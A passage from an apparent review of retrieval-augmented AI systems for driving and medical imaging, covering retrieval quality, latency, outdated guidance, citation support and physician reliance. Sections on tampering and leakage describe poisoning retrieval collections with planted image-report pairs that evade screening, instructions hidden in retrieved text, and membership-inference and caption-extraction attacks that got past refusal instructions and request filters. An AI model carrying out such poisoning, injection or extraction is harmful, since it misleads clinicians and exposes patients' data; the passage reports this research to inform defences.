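On the freeway, random scenes reduced path error 86% as much as similar scenes did. GPT-4o-mini had been driving too slowly there, and almost any example would show it how fast people drive. At intersections, random scenes didn't reduce collisions at all, while similar scenes nearly halved them. The filter, which removes retrieved scenes whose vehicles stand in different relations to one another, reduced collisions further. Someone who measured only path error could easily mistake the benefit of having any example for the benefit of a good search. The paper gives the test size only as hundreds of scenes, so the differences in collisions may reflect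 only a handful of cases.

Chang and colleagues write that random scenes can cause hallucination, but retrieving them never gave worse results than retrieving nothing on their measures of driving errors. Mismatched reports did far more harm in Idoko and colleagues' experiment, but those reports conflicted with the current case, and a random traffic scene may not.

*PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026) adds retrieval to planners that turn camera images into a path without using language. It stores embeddings of Google Street View images every five metres along each lane. As the car drives, the system looks up 20 of them, covering about 100 metres of the planned route, so the planner can take account of a stop sign or crossing not yet visible to the cameras.

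One planner improved more when it retrieved stored images along its planned route than when it retrieved the nearest ones. Its score, which combines safety, progress and comfort, rose from 81.7 to 84.4 with images along the route and to 82.1 with the nearest images.

One experiment simulated a failed search by replacing the street images with images from a place 500 metres away. On a harder test set, a different planner scored 44.9 without retrieval, 47.9 with the correct images and 38.5 with the wrong ones. The score probably fell because attention weights add up to 1, so if every item in the planner's memory is wrong, all the weight still goes to wrong items.

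The full system therefore adds a few learned tokens that are the same for every scene and can absorb this weight. A gate also compares the planner's state $S$ with the result $\tilde{S}$ of consulting the memory, and sets how much of the result to add:

$$S' = S + G \odot \tilde{S},$$

where each entry of $G$ lies between 0 and 1. If an entry of $G$ is 0.1, only a tenth of that part of the retrieved information reaches the planner. With correct images, 29% of the attention on the memory went to the learned tokens. With wrong images, 97% did. The full system scored 48.6 with correct images and 45.3 with wrong ones, so a failed search left it about as good as the planner without retrieval.

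This is the clearest demonstration among these driving systems that a design can limit the harm from bad retrieval. But images from half a kilometre away are probably easy to recognise as wrong. Yeon and colleagues did not test images that would match the current view almost everywhere, such as one of the correct street taken before a stop sign was removed, or one that an attacker had altered slightly.

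Retrieval clearly helped when the car's cameras failed. With simulated heavy mud on the cameras, the score fell from 44.9 to 21.0 without retrieval, and from 48.6 to 32.8 with it. The stored images show the actual place ahead, unlike other patients' reports, but they can go out of date, as a patient's own earlier X-rays can.

In *Spatial Retrieval Augmented Autonomous Driving*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also retrieve stored images by location, and report gains on some of five tasks, from detecting objects to planning. As a safeguard, the role the gate plays in PriorEye, they estimate how reliable the retrieved images are and weight them accordingly.

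### Retrieving traffic rules

A rule applies to every car in its jurisdiction, so a system that retrieves rules doesn't have to find a matching scene. It has to find the right rule and establish the facts. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Driving with Regulation*, divide the work as follows:

1. GPT-4o examines the camera images and writes a short description of the situation.
2. A search finds the most relevant paragraphs in state law, city regulations, the state driving manual, court cases and a list of driving customs, then the five most relevant sentences within them.
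3. GPT-4o sorts these into binding rules and safety advice, and judges whether each possible action is legal and whether it is safe.
4. The system selects the actions that are both.

The researchers wrote 30 text scenarios for Boston. GPT-4o made the right decision in 76% of them without the rules and in all of them with the rules. This shows that the model can apply a rule when the search finds it. The result is weaker evidence about driving, because the researchers drew the scenarios from Boston's regulations and driving manual, so the collection being searched was likely to contain the answers. The text also states the facts of each scene, which a camera system would first have to work out.

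In two of the paper's examples, GPT-4o without retrieval rejected a legal manoeuvre, such as a left turn on red from one one-way street into another. In three others, it wrongly called an action legal but also called it unsafe, so the system would have rejected it anyway. In these five cases, retrieval corrected the legal reasoning or removed needless caution, but none of these corrections prevented an unsafe manoeuvre.

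The system was right on 32 of 35 real nuScenes images that the team selected for their relevance to traffic law. The team reports no result without retrieval for these images, so it is unknown how much the rules helped. In one example from Singapore, the system correctly rejected a right turn on red, which is legal in Boston, after the team changed only the documents, replacing Boston's with Singapore's. Changing the rules this way requires no retraining, which is a practical advantage over rules that engineers code by hand.

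The weak point is the first step, where GPT-4o writes the description used for the search. If GPT-4o overlooks a "No Turn on Red" sign, the search may return the general rule that permits the turn. The system could then approve an illegal turn and cite a real law to support it.

### Latency and the distance from the road

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers almost 14 metres in a second. The table shows how far it would go during the delays the papers report. The papers use different hardware and include different steps in their figures.

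| System | What the time covers | Time | Distance at 50 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAG-Driver | Whole answer | about 4 s | 56 m |
| Driving with Regulation | Search and judgement, with explanation | 2 s | 28 m |
| Driving with Regulation | Search and judgement, with rule numbers only | 0.67 s | 9 m |
| PriorEye | Whole planning step | 0.067 s | 0.9 m |
| Driving-RAG | Embedding and search only | about 0.03 s | 0.4 m |

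Searching takes up little of these systems' running time. In PriorEye, which encodes its street images in advance, retrieval adds 9.3 milliseconds to the planner's time. Driving-RAG takes about 30 milliseconds to embed a scene and search a collection of 100,000, most of which the team created by interpolating between real scenes. The language model is the slow part, especially when it has to write an explanation. RAG-Driver's next control signal arrives about four seconds late, so it could not steer a car on the hardware the team used.

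Cai and colleagues intend their system to make general decisions about once a second while other software steers. Only the version without explanations meets that target, and their timing covers the search and the judgement but not GPT-4o's initial reading of the images. Faster models will probably shorten these delays, since the times for RAG-Driver and Driving with Regulation come from 2024. For now, PriorEye is the only system here fast enough to steer, and it produces no explanations.

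The tests also differ from real driving. RAG-Driver and RAD predict what a recorded driver did, so their errors don't affect what happens next. If the model steers slightly too far left, the next frame still shows the car where the human put it, whereas on the road the next decision would start from the wrong position. A simulator includes this effect, so VLADriver-RAG's eight or nine routes are more relevant to safety than a lower prediction error. But Zhao and colleagues tested only in simulation, where the images are simpler than those from a real street.

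Cai and colleagues tested their system on the road, on the UCLA campus in Los Angeles. A person drove while the system made decisions without controlling the car. They report strong performance and describe two correct decisions, but give no error rate. None of these experiments put a retrieval system in control of a car on a real road.

### Whether the explanation is the real cause

Yuan and colleagues present RAG-Driver's reasons as faithful accounts of its decisions. A reason is faithful if the factor it names influenced the action. If the model writes that the car is stopping because traffic has stopped, removing the stopped traffic from the video should change the predicted speed. The main experiments instead compare the model's reasons with what a human expert wrote about another person's driving. A model can match that text without using the same factor to predict the speed.

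In the ablation, visual search raised the score for reasons, which measures how closely they match human explanations, from 58.9 to 83.1. The speed error rose from 0.67 to 0.78, and the course error stayed the same. A higher score for reasons is therefore no sign of better control. This gives some grounds for doubting the reasons but doesn't prove that they are false.

RAG-Driver writes its reason before the control signal, so the reason becomes part of the context for predicting speed and could influence it. Researchers could measure this influence by replacing the reason with a false one and checking how much the predicted speed changes. A change would show that the model uses its stated reason, but that reason could still be wrong about the road.

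Comparing GPT-4o's judgements with and without retrieved traffic rules partly tests whether the rules affect its decisions. Across the 30 Boston scenarios, it judged 82% of the 76 possible actions correctly without the rules, or about 62. In those cases it didn't need the rule that the full system cites, even if the rule is accurate and relevant. In the other 14 or so, its judgement changed when the rules were available, which is good evidence that the retrieved text affected the decision.

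## Errors, tampering and patient data in the retrieval collection

GPT-4o judged the Boston traffic scenarios better with retrieved rules because the researchers had given it the right laws to search. A hospital that uses its own archive as the retrieval collection can be less sure of the contents. The archive covers only the patients the hospital has seen and includes the errors in their reports, and the guidelines stored with it may be out of date. The patient records are also confidential, and the system gives retrieved records to a model with every query.

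### Size, balance and origin

A small collection may hold no example of a rare condition. If the condition affects a share $p$ of patients and the collection covers $n$ patients, the chance that none of them has it is $(1-p)^n$. The 400 studies that Idoko and colleagues searched come from only 99 patients, so a condition affecting one patient in 500 has an 82% chance of being absent. In that case, the retriever would still return three reports, none of them about that condition. A collection covering 10,000 patients would hold about 20 examples, but the retriever would still have to find them.

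The mix of normal and abnormal reports in the collection also matters. In the same experiment, the search found at least one report with a matching condition for 55 of the 72 abnormal X-rays, but it rarely found three normal reports for a normal X-ray. The second standard is stricter, so the gap looks larger than it is. Adding normal reports would probably help keep copied findings out of healthy patients' reports. But it could also displace the abnormal reports that help the model mention findings it would otherwise miss, so a hospital might get fewer hallucinations but more omissions. Idoko and colleagues didn't vary the mix, so the size of this trade-off is unknown.

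Two studies varied the size of the collection and got different results. *An Iterative Optimizing Framework for Radiology Report Summarization with ChatGPT* (2023) used similar past reports as examples for summarising a radiologist's findings. Word overlap with the radiologist's own summary rose gradually as the collection grew from 10,000 reports to the full MIMIC-CXR training set. *MAC-RRG* (2026), which generates X-ray reports, instead varied the number of passages of medical knowledge. Going from 200 to 400 passages generally helped, but 1,500 lowered every word-overlap score, possibly because the extra passages were redundant or only loosely relevant. A larger archive of cases is more likely to contain a close match, but a larger collection of general knowledge may mostly add passages that are related to the case without quite fitting it. Both studies measured word overlap, so their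 results are weak evidence about hallucination.

The source of the collection can also inflate results. AdaRAG-CT, the chest CT system, searches sentences from the same reports that its language model trained on, so the collection adds no outside medical knowledge. Liang and colleagues say they can't fully separate the benefit of retrieval from the effect of retrieving cases close to the training patients. When they divided the test cases by overlap with the collection, the result was consistent with this concern.

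*A Vision-language Framework for Comparative Reasoning in Radiology* (2026) distinguishes between two tests. In the first, the query and the archive come from the same unfamiliar hospital, while in the second, the system searches a different hospital's archive. The second test is closer to the situation of a clinic that buys a ready-made collection, and it is probably harder because image embeddings also capture differences between scanners.

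### Mistaken documents

Reports written by people contain errors. In the Seoul study, for example, every reader missed a faint pneumonia. If a hospital stores such reports unchecked, the model may base a later patient's draft report on one that missed the same condition.

In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) measured how faulty documents affect answers, but only for text. They turned 14,042 exam questions on 57 subjects into short reference articles. A language model then wrote 12 faulty versions of each article, some with a wrong answer, some with wrong numbers and some with uninformative filler. Five models answered 700 of the questions, with five retrieved passages per question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

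| | No retrieval | Correct articles only | Articles with a wrong answer substituted | All articles mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 52.2 | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 74.7 | 95.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 50.4 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 81.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 27.2 | 74.7 |

The models are almost equally accurate when the articles are correct, so a test on a clean collection doesn't show which of them would stay accurate with a bad one. Accuracy without retrieval doesn't show this either. Qwen3-32B beat Claude Opus 4.6 without retrieval, but scored 45 points lower when every article gave a wrong answer. Filler did little damage, probably because it contains no false claims. Accuracy with filler stayed between 89.1% and 99.4%.

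In the mixed collection, about 79% of the retrieved passages were faulty, yet three of the five models still did better with retrieval than without it. This offers only limited reassurance, because half the faulty versions contained only wrong numbers or filler, and the articles with wrong numbers still gave the correct answer. The correct articles also state the answer to the test question directly, which another patient's report never does.

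### Outdated and conflicting guidance

A guideline that was correct when a hospital stored it can be wrong a year later. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from cancer care. In 2025, the European Association of Urology dropped its recommendations for sacituzumab govitecan after the drug lost its US approval for urothelial cancer, the most common form of bladder cancer. A system that retrieves the previous version could recommend the drug, cite the guideline accurately, and delay a better treatment.

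Similarity search offers little protection against outdated guidelines, because two versions of a guideline share most of their wording. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* describes a collection with 109 guidelines and consensus documents from 2012 to 2024, cut into passages of at most 500 tokens. A passage from the middle of a guideline may not mention its year. Excluding all older documents could remove current guidance, since a 2012 document may still be the latest on its subject.

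Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, tested whether search keeps models' answers current. They built 721 multiple-choice questions from changes between versions of the same guideline. The options include the current recommendation, the outdated one, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 79.7% of the time without search, 85.3% with a set of search tools called ToolUniverse and 76.55% with another called Biomni. For GPT-4.1, the same tools changed the score by about one point in either direction.

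The range is from about 23 fewer correct answers to 40 more. Elsewhere, the paper gives GPT-5's accuracy without search as 70.69%, and the gap between the two baselines is larger than any of these effects. Guan and colleagues examined one failure in which the system found the right guideline but also fetched other documents from the web, and the model answered wrongly. They attribute the error to conflict between the sources, which is plausible but based on a single example.

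Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, studied how contradictions between retrieved documents affect answers. Five language models answered six questions about each of 1,476 medicines from Australian patient leaflets, using research abstracts published between 1975 and 2025. The average ROUGE-1 score, which measures words shared with the leaflet, was 0.131 with the five most similar abstracts and 0.114 with the five most contradictory. The paper reports this as a fall of 18.2%, but the scores in its table give about 13%.

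Even that overstates the effect of contradiction. With the five least contradictory abstracts, the score was 0.118, so most of the fall seems to come from no longer choosing abstracts by similarity. The formula for the "most similar" set also favours recent publications, which is another difference between the conditions. Contradiction may still be dangerous, but this experiment is weak evidence for that, and shared words are a poor measure of whether medical advice is correct. Neither team measured how often a model repeats an outdated recommendation because the collection still contains it, and neither used images.

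### Planted images and reports

An attacker who can add items to a collection can try to make the retriever return them and the model base its answers on them. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) planted medical images paired with plausible but wrong reports. The planted pairs made up less than 1% of each collection, and the attack did not require knowing what users would ask. The system retrieved one item per query.

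The table shows GPT-5's accuracy, rescaled so that 0 is the accuracy of random guessing and 100 is perfect accuracy. The last column covers only the queries where the search returned a planted item.

| | No retrieval | Clean collection | Collection with planted items | Planted item retrieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes-or-no questions, IU-Xray | 88.28 | 93.90 | 91.96 | 87.44 |
| Yes-or-no questions, MIMIC-CXR | 61.34 | 73.16 | 63.46 | 50.00 |
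| Tissue images, CRC100k | 45.39 | 92.02 | 77.35 | 0.00 |
| Tissue images, MHIST | 31.43 | 69.21 | 48.87 | 30.00 |

(The clean scores are averages over several retrievers and the third column uses only CLIP, so small differences mean little.)

The average score across all five models and all tasks fell by 8.78%. The paper doesn't report what share of answers changed. Undoing the rescaling shows a net loss of about five correct answers in 100 on the MIMIC-CXR questions, though more answers than that may have changed.

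In all four rows, GPT-5 did better with the tampered collection than with no retrieval. A hospital that watched only its average accuracy might conclude that retrieval was working. The harm falls on the patients whose images bring up a planted item. When this happened with one set of tissue images, the model did no better than guessing.

The team tried three ways of screening a collection in advance: looking for unusual groups of images, looking for unusual groups of texts, and discarding pairs whose image and text fit poorly. The planted items still reached the model almost as often as they did without screening. Filters applied during the search didn't stop the attack either. Such screens detect material that stands out, and the planted items resembled genuine ones.

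Attacks on text collections can be even more effective. Yang, Ma and Du report that one such attack, PoisonedRAG, succeeded more than 90% of the time. They also describe a defence, RobustRAG, which processes each retrieved passage separately before combining the results, so that a few false passages can't determine the answer. This requires several passages, so it could not have helped a system that retrieves only one.

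A planted document can also contain instructions instead of false facts. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* warns that text in a retrieved web page or clinical note may change the model's behaviour, and describes this as often a more pressing risk than corrupted training data.

### Leakage of patient information

Most report-writing systems show the model other patients' records, so ordinary use can disclose them. LLaVA copied passages from such records, disclosing patient data even though MIMIC-CXR contains no names. Idoko and colleagues treat even the generated reports as restricted, so they plan to release their code but not the reports. Other researchers must regenerate the reports under the data's access terms.

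Removing names also gives little protection against someone who already knows whose scan it is. An insurer or former partner with a copy of a person's X-ray could submit it and ask what the system has on file. Al-Lawati and Wang (2026), in *Do Multimodal RAG Systems Leak Data?*, tested this with three open models and a collection of about 2,500 medical images. Half of the 1,000 test images were in the collection. The models' answers revealed which ones with 90% to 95% accuracy and almost no false alarms. If a clinic treats only one disease, learning that a person's scan is in its collection may be enough to reveal their diagnosis.

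When the image was in the collection, the models repeated its exact caption in 38% to 45% of cases. A second ranking step lowered this rate by dropping the right item about 40% of the time. Without that step, the models repeated 54% to 78% of the captions. Larger collections of 5,000 and 10,000 images leaked fewer exact captions because they contained more similar images, so a small hospital is at a disadvantage here as well.

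An attacker may not even need a scan to extract images from the collection. In *Beyond Text*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sent 500 queries, none using an image from the collection, to systems that can produce both images and text. The queries retrieved 101 different medical images. Gemini 2.0 Flash reproduced 81 of them almost identically and Lumina-mGPT reproduced 73, though a stricter measure of similarity gives 46 and 41. These images are a small part of a collection of 79,789. A model that writes only text can't leak an image this way, but it can still describe one.

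Both teams used ROCOv2, a public set of images and captions from medical articles, so they exposed no private data. Captions are shorter than radiology reports and may be easier for a model to repeat exactly.

### Controls on the collection

A record of where each item came from lets staff trace a bad sentence and remove its source. *NeuroSymb-MRG* (2026), a system for radiology reports, also marks each part of a draft as coming from a rule or from a retrieved report. If a rule and a retrieved report contradict each other strongly enough, the system leaves that part for a clinician. These measures expose some errors, but a report of known origin can still be wrong.

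The *RAGStress* experiment gives an upper limit for what labels can achieve, because the researchers had created the errors themselves and knew which articles contained them. When a filter admitted only articles labelled as correct, accuracy rose from a range of 74.7–95.0% to at least 98.6%. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a more realistic method, RAGRank, which gives more weight to authoritative sources. This could help with guidelines and web pages, but it offers little help within a hospital archive where every report comes from the same department.

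Each stored guideline passage could carry its date and a note of what replaced it, so that the search can skip superseded versions. The experiments on outdated and contradictory documents don't test such a filter. The collection should still keep the old versions, because a reviewer may need to judge a past treatment by the rules of its time. When Guan and colleagues asked for the recommendation in an earlier version, GPT-5 alone was right 37.73% of the time, compared with 51.87% with ToolUniverse, a larger gain than on current guidance.

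Some indirect evidence supports reviewing items before they enter the collection. In MCRAG, the proposed medical links slightly lowered accuracy until people had checked and pruned them. But checking a graph of links is far less work than rereading a whole archive of reports. A hospital could start with the reports that its search returns most often, since errors in those reach the most patients. This might also catch planted items that match many different queries, which the automatic screens missed.

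Access limits must be enforced outside the model. Al-Lawati and Wang instructed the models to refuse questions about the retrieved examples, but none refused. They then tested five other language models as filters for incoming requests. Two classified the request for a caption as unsafe and a third classified it as suspicious, but all five allowed the question about whether an image was in the collection. Searching only records that the user has permission to read is more dependable, because the answer then can't reveal any others. For a doctor, those records might be the current patient's earlier films and reports, but most of the report-writing systems described above depend on searching other patients' films and reports.

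## Whether cited sources support the answers

Many systems print a citation after each statement, so that readers as well as hospital staff can trace it to its source. A citation can seem to settle four questions at once:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Is it relevant?
3. Does it support the sentence?
4. Is the sentence true of this patient?

Suppose a system drafted a report on the feverish woman in Seoul and wrote, "The tip of the endotracheal tube lies 4 cm above the carina (Case 2)." (The carina is the point where the windpipe divides.) Case 2 is a real report in the hospital's archive, and it is relevant because it describes another feverish patient whose film looks much like hers. It also supports the sentence word for word, because that patient had a breathing tube. But the woman in Seoul had none, so the sentence is false. A reader could catch the error by looking at her own film, but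 not by opening the cited report.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* draws similar distinctions for health information from AI, and argues that the way citations are usually displayed often shows only whether the source exists. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes MediEval, a benchmark that treats whether a claim is medically true separately from whether a particular patient's record supports it. The same paper also addresses the problem that several cited papers may all report one trial, and so add less evidence than they appear to.

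The best measurements of citation support come from text-only systems. These results cover how often a cited source exists, is relevant and supports the sentence that cites it, but they can't show whether that sentence fits a patient's X-ray.

### What a citation requirement checks

The system that Samanta built for drafting the conclusions of chest X-ray reports does work with images. Once it has retrieved similar cases, it enforces citations in three steps:

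1. The system turns the conclusions of the retrieved reports into short numbered extracts.
2. A small language model writes a draft that must include the case numbers. If the output is malformed or strays too far from the extracts, a fixed program summarises them instead.
3. The system checks how many of the expected case numbers appear in the draft. This share is the citation coverage.

Coverage averaged 0.867, which Samanta takes to mean that most statements rest on cited evidence. But the check only detects whether case numbers are present, so a draft that credited Case 1 with a finding from Case 3, or from neither case, would score just as well. Samanta acknowledges that coverage is an imperfect proxy for correctness, and no radiologist reviewed the drafts.

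The system's recall of more than 0.95 is also easy to misread. A search counts as successful if at least one of the five retrieved cases shares a positive CheXpert label with the patient, so one shared finding, such as pleural effusion, is enough regardless of what else the five reports contain. The figure also comes from an offline test that combined the embeddings of the image and the report text, apparently including the test patient's own report. The deployed system searches with only the image, and image-only recall was 0.633. Five cases picked at random would match that recall if 18% of the collection shared a label with the patient, and Samanta gives no random baseline.

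Even the offline figure may be too high. The 2,696 image-report pairs come from at most 2,000 examinations, so some examinations must appear more than once with the same report. The paper doesn't mention excluding these duplicates from the search results.

The system checks its confidence by applying a similarity threshold to the best match. This check stopped none of the X-rays in the internal test, but it stopped a photograph that wasn't of a chest, so it can catch the wrong kind of image. It probably can't catch an unsuitable report, since Idoko and colleagues found that similarity scores hardly differed between harmful and harmless retrievals.

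### From the search results to the cited sources

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts examine each stage of a text-only system. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) answered 100 questions from real patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with and without 16 retrieved passages per question. The passages came from a collection that included research articles, guidelines, textbooks and Wikipedia. The experts made 80,502 judgements in total.

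The search was the weakest stage. The experts counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported one of the statements that a correct answer must contain. Only 22% of the passages met this standard, and for 31% of the questions none did. Together, the 16 passages retrieved for each question supported a third of the essential statements. The standard is demanding, since a passage on the right disease fails if it supports none of these statements. But some passages were not even on the right subject. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama's answer described the character.

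The next table shows what the models did with the passages.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cited passages that were relevant | 41.2% | 43.0% |
| Relevant passages that the model cited | 48.6% | 27.5% |
| References from outside the retrieved passages | 10.2% | 37.8% |
| Share of those outside references that the team could not find | 13.3% | 77.2% |
| Change in fully correct answers with retrieval | −6.0 points | −1.0 point |
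| Change in essential statements covered | −0.4 points | −5.4 points |

If the models had cited retrieved passages at random, about 22% of those citations would have been relevant. They did roughly twice as well, but each still cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. The two middle rows imply that about 1% of GPT-4o's references and 29% of Llama's were untraceable, often with invented titles or authors. Llama, the smaller model, made up references even though it had been given real documents.

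With retrieval, the number of fully correct answers fell by 12 out of 200 for GPT-4o and by 2 out of 200 for Llama. The experts agreed only moderately on what was factually correct, so the smaller drop means little. Still, there is no sign here that retrieval made the answers more accurate.

Kim and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's statements were true 97.1% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 95.2% when they cited an irrelevant one, so an irrelevant citation was hardly a sign that the statement was false. For Llama, the figures were 93.8% and 85.5%. Most statements that cited an irrelevant passage were therefore true, presumably because the models could produce the right answer without it.

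A genuine source can also lead to a wrong conclusion. One question mentioned a patient whose prolactin, a hormone, measured 28 ng/mL. GPT-4o judged this normal without retrieval but abnormal with it, apparently because a retrieved passage gave an upper limit of 25, which did not apply to the case. This is the closest text equivalent of the breathing tube example in Case 2.

Better retrieval helped the weaker model, Llama. Kim and colleagues trained a filter on the experts' judgements to remove irrelevant passages, and used the model's first answer as a new search query. On MedQA, a set of exam questions, Llama scored 67.2% without retrieval, 66.0% with 16 unfiltered passages and 76.2% with both changes. GPT-4o scored 92.2% without retrieval and did not improve on this set. These tests measured correct answers, so they don't show whether the citations improved.

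### Whether a source supports the whole sentence

In 2025, Kevin Wu and colleagues published SourceCheckup in *Nature Communications*, a text-only study that tested whether the web pages language models cite for medical questions support their answers. According to Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, the study found that half or more of the responses lacked full support. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that a working link did not guarantee that the page supported the answer, even for models with retrieval.

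One unsupported statement is enough for a whole response to fail, so that result doesn't mean that half of the statements lacked support. If each statement had a 90% chance of being supported by its sources, independently of the others, only 48% of responses with seven statements would be fully supported.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether sources supported each claim in a model's answers in September 2026, again using only text. They gave 14 models sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and asked 222 questions written to be answerable from them. Each model had to follow every claim with an exact quotation. A program checked that the quotation appeared in the guideline, and another language model judged whether the quotation supported every point in the claim. The table gives percentages of each model's claims.

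| | Has an exact quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Full support in quotation or sections read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

In most of the failures, the quotation supported only part of the claim. Claude Opus 5, for instance, advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Its quotation included the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting week. Across all 14 models, 7,049 claims had an exact quotation. The judge found that only 118 of these had no support from the quotation and only 2 were contradicted by it.

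For the last column, the team had a language model search the guideline sections for the missing evidence. The model usually found it, so the claims mostly did come from the guidelines, but a reader would have had to do the same search to confirm them. Claude Opus 5 also writes longer sentences than GPT-5.4, which explains part of the gap between the two models. Most models did better when the prompt asked for quotations that cover every point, so the scores depend partly on the prompt.

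Two of the researchers checked 70 of the judge's verdicts and agreed closely with them. The test is still close to a best case, because the guidelines always contained the answer. Zhang and colleagues also stress that support differs from correctness, since the quoted guideline may be outdated and a claim may be correct even if its quotation is incomplete.

People also cite sources that don't fully support their statements. *Med-V1* (2026) used an automatic checker on published clinical guidelines and found that the cited source strongly supported the statement in 24.4% of cases and partly supported it in another 29.8%. One guideline said that exercise before knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the trial it cited had found no lasting benefit over that period. These figures come from an automatic checker and a different task, so they don't show that the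 models cite better than doctors do. They do suggest that requiring full support for every citation would set a higher standard than medicine currently meets.

Training can make cited evidence more likely to support a model's claims. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), two physicians checked 300 claims from two versions of a medical model. The cited evidence did not support 29.9% of claims from the version trained only on final answers, compared with 5.2% from the version also trained to use evidence faithfully. The sample deliberately included extra claims that an automatic judge had flagged, so neither figure is a general error rate.

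Some answers have no citations to check. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) collected the summaries that Google Search generated for 3,481 medical questions. Of these summaries, 327 cited no source, which was more likely when the question was long, complex or risky.

### Whether readers check

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people using general chatbots rarely looked at the sources, though their satisfaction was high. ChatGPT's users were the most active, hovering over about 22% of references and clicking on about 12%.

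Clinicians have more reason to check, but their checks may miss cases where a reputable source doesn't support the sentence that cites it. In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, American and Dutch physicians said they relied on their own knowledge and gut feeling, reread the text, and looked at how reliable the cited source was. Checking references gave them a sense of security.

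Some clinicians seem not to have noticed even when a cited source did not exist. In *Evolving Consultation*, eye doctors answered questions with help from ChatGPT-4o. In the assisted answers, 44% of the references were hallucinated, compared with 5% in the answers ChatGPT-4o wrote alone. The study didn't test this difference statistically, and the doctors may have changed some references themselves. The assisted answers were more coherent and comprehensive, but not significantly more factual.

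Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. Participants reported more trust when an answer had citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations reported less trust, though people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check. The experiment measured stated trust, and its participants were not making clinical decisions.

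*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured physicians' preferences instead. In this text-only study, 149 American physicians compared answers from OpenEvidence, a clinical search tool, with answers from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without knowing which tool had written each answer. A randomly chosen third of the physicians saw the citations. OpenEvidence came first both with and without visible citations, so they can't explain its lead.

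The physicians who saw only the text also rated the quality of the sources, and OpenEvidence had its largest lead on this measure. These physicians must have judged the sources largely from the answer itself. When two physicians compared the same pair of answers, they barely agreed more than chance on which was easier to verify (kappa of 0.09, where 0 is chance agreement). The questions came from OpenEvidence's platform, and the company also sent out the survey.

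### When a citation accompanies a wrong answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026), a text-based study, provides the most direct evidence on clinical decisions. In it, 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. They first answered alone, then saw the answer and cited passages from CORA, a retrieval system. They then judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, after which they could change their own.

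Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Their response to CORA depended heavily on whether they thought at least one citation supported its answer.

| | Citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CORA right, physician initially wrong: corrected the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
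| CORA wrong, physician initially right: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When CORA was wrong and a citation seemed to support it, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. This happened even though they had to assess every citation and the relevant sentences were highlighted, which is probably more checking than ordinary users would do.

But the comparison doesn't prove that the citations caused the errors. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who found the answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it. The bottom row covers only 48 decisions. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it can't show how much the citations contributed to the overall gain. Chanda and colleagues recommend an experiment that randomly pairs right and wrong answers with good and bad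 citations, which would settle both points.

A passage can be outdated or describe a different kind of patient and still say exactly what a wrong answer says. They therefore go too far in arguing that no source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers. If a passage does support a wrong answer, asking physicians to check that support more carefully would not catch the error.

The difficulty extends beyond citations. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, found that clinicians often could not tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice. Explanations sometimes helped, but sometimes led clinicians to accept more incorrect advice.

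### The value of being able to trace an answer

Checking citations can help a reader judge whether an answer is right. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supporting citation and 65.8% when they didn't, so an answer without one deserves more suspicion. But checking citations still misses many errors. The percentages imply that CORA got 24 of these questions wrong, and most of the physicians found a supporting citation for 11 of those wrong answers.

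A citation can also make an error easier to find, even when the cited source is not evidence about the patient. In the draft about the woman in Seoul, the radiologist can see from the label "Case 2" that the sentence about the tube came from someone else's report. Without the label, the sentence would look like an observation from her film. The radiologist still has to look at the film, but now has a specific reason to check for a tube.

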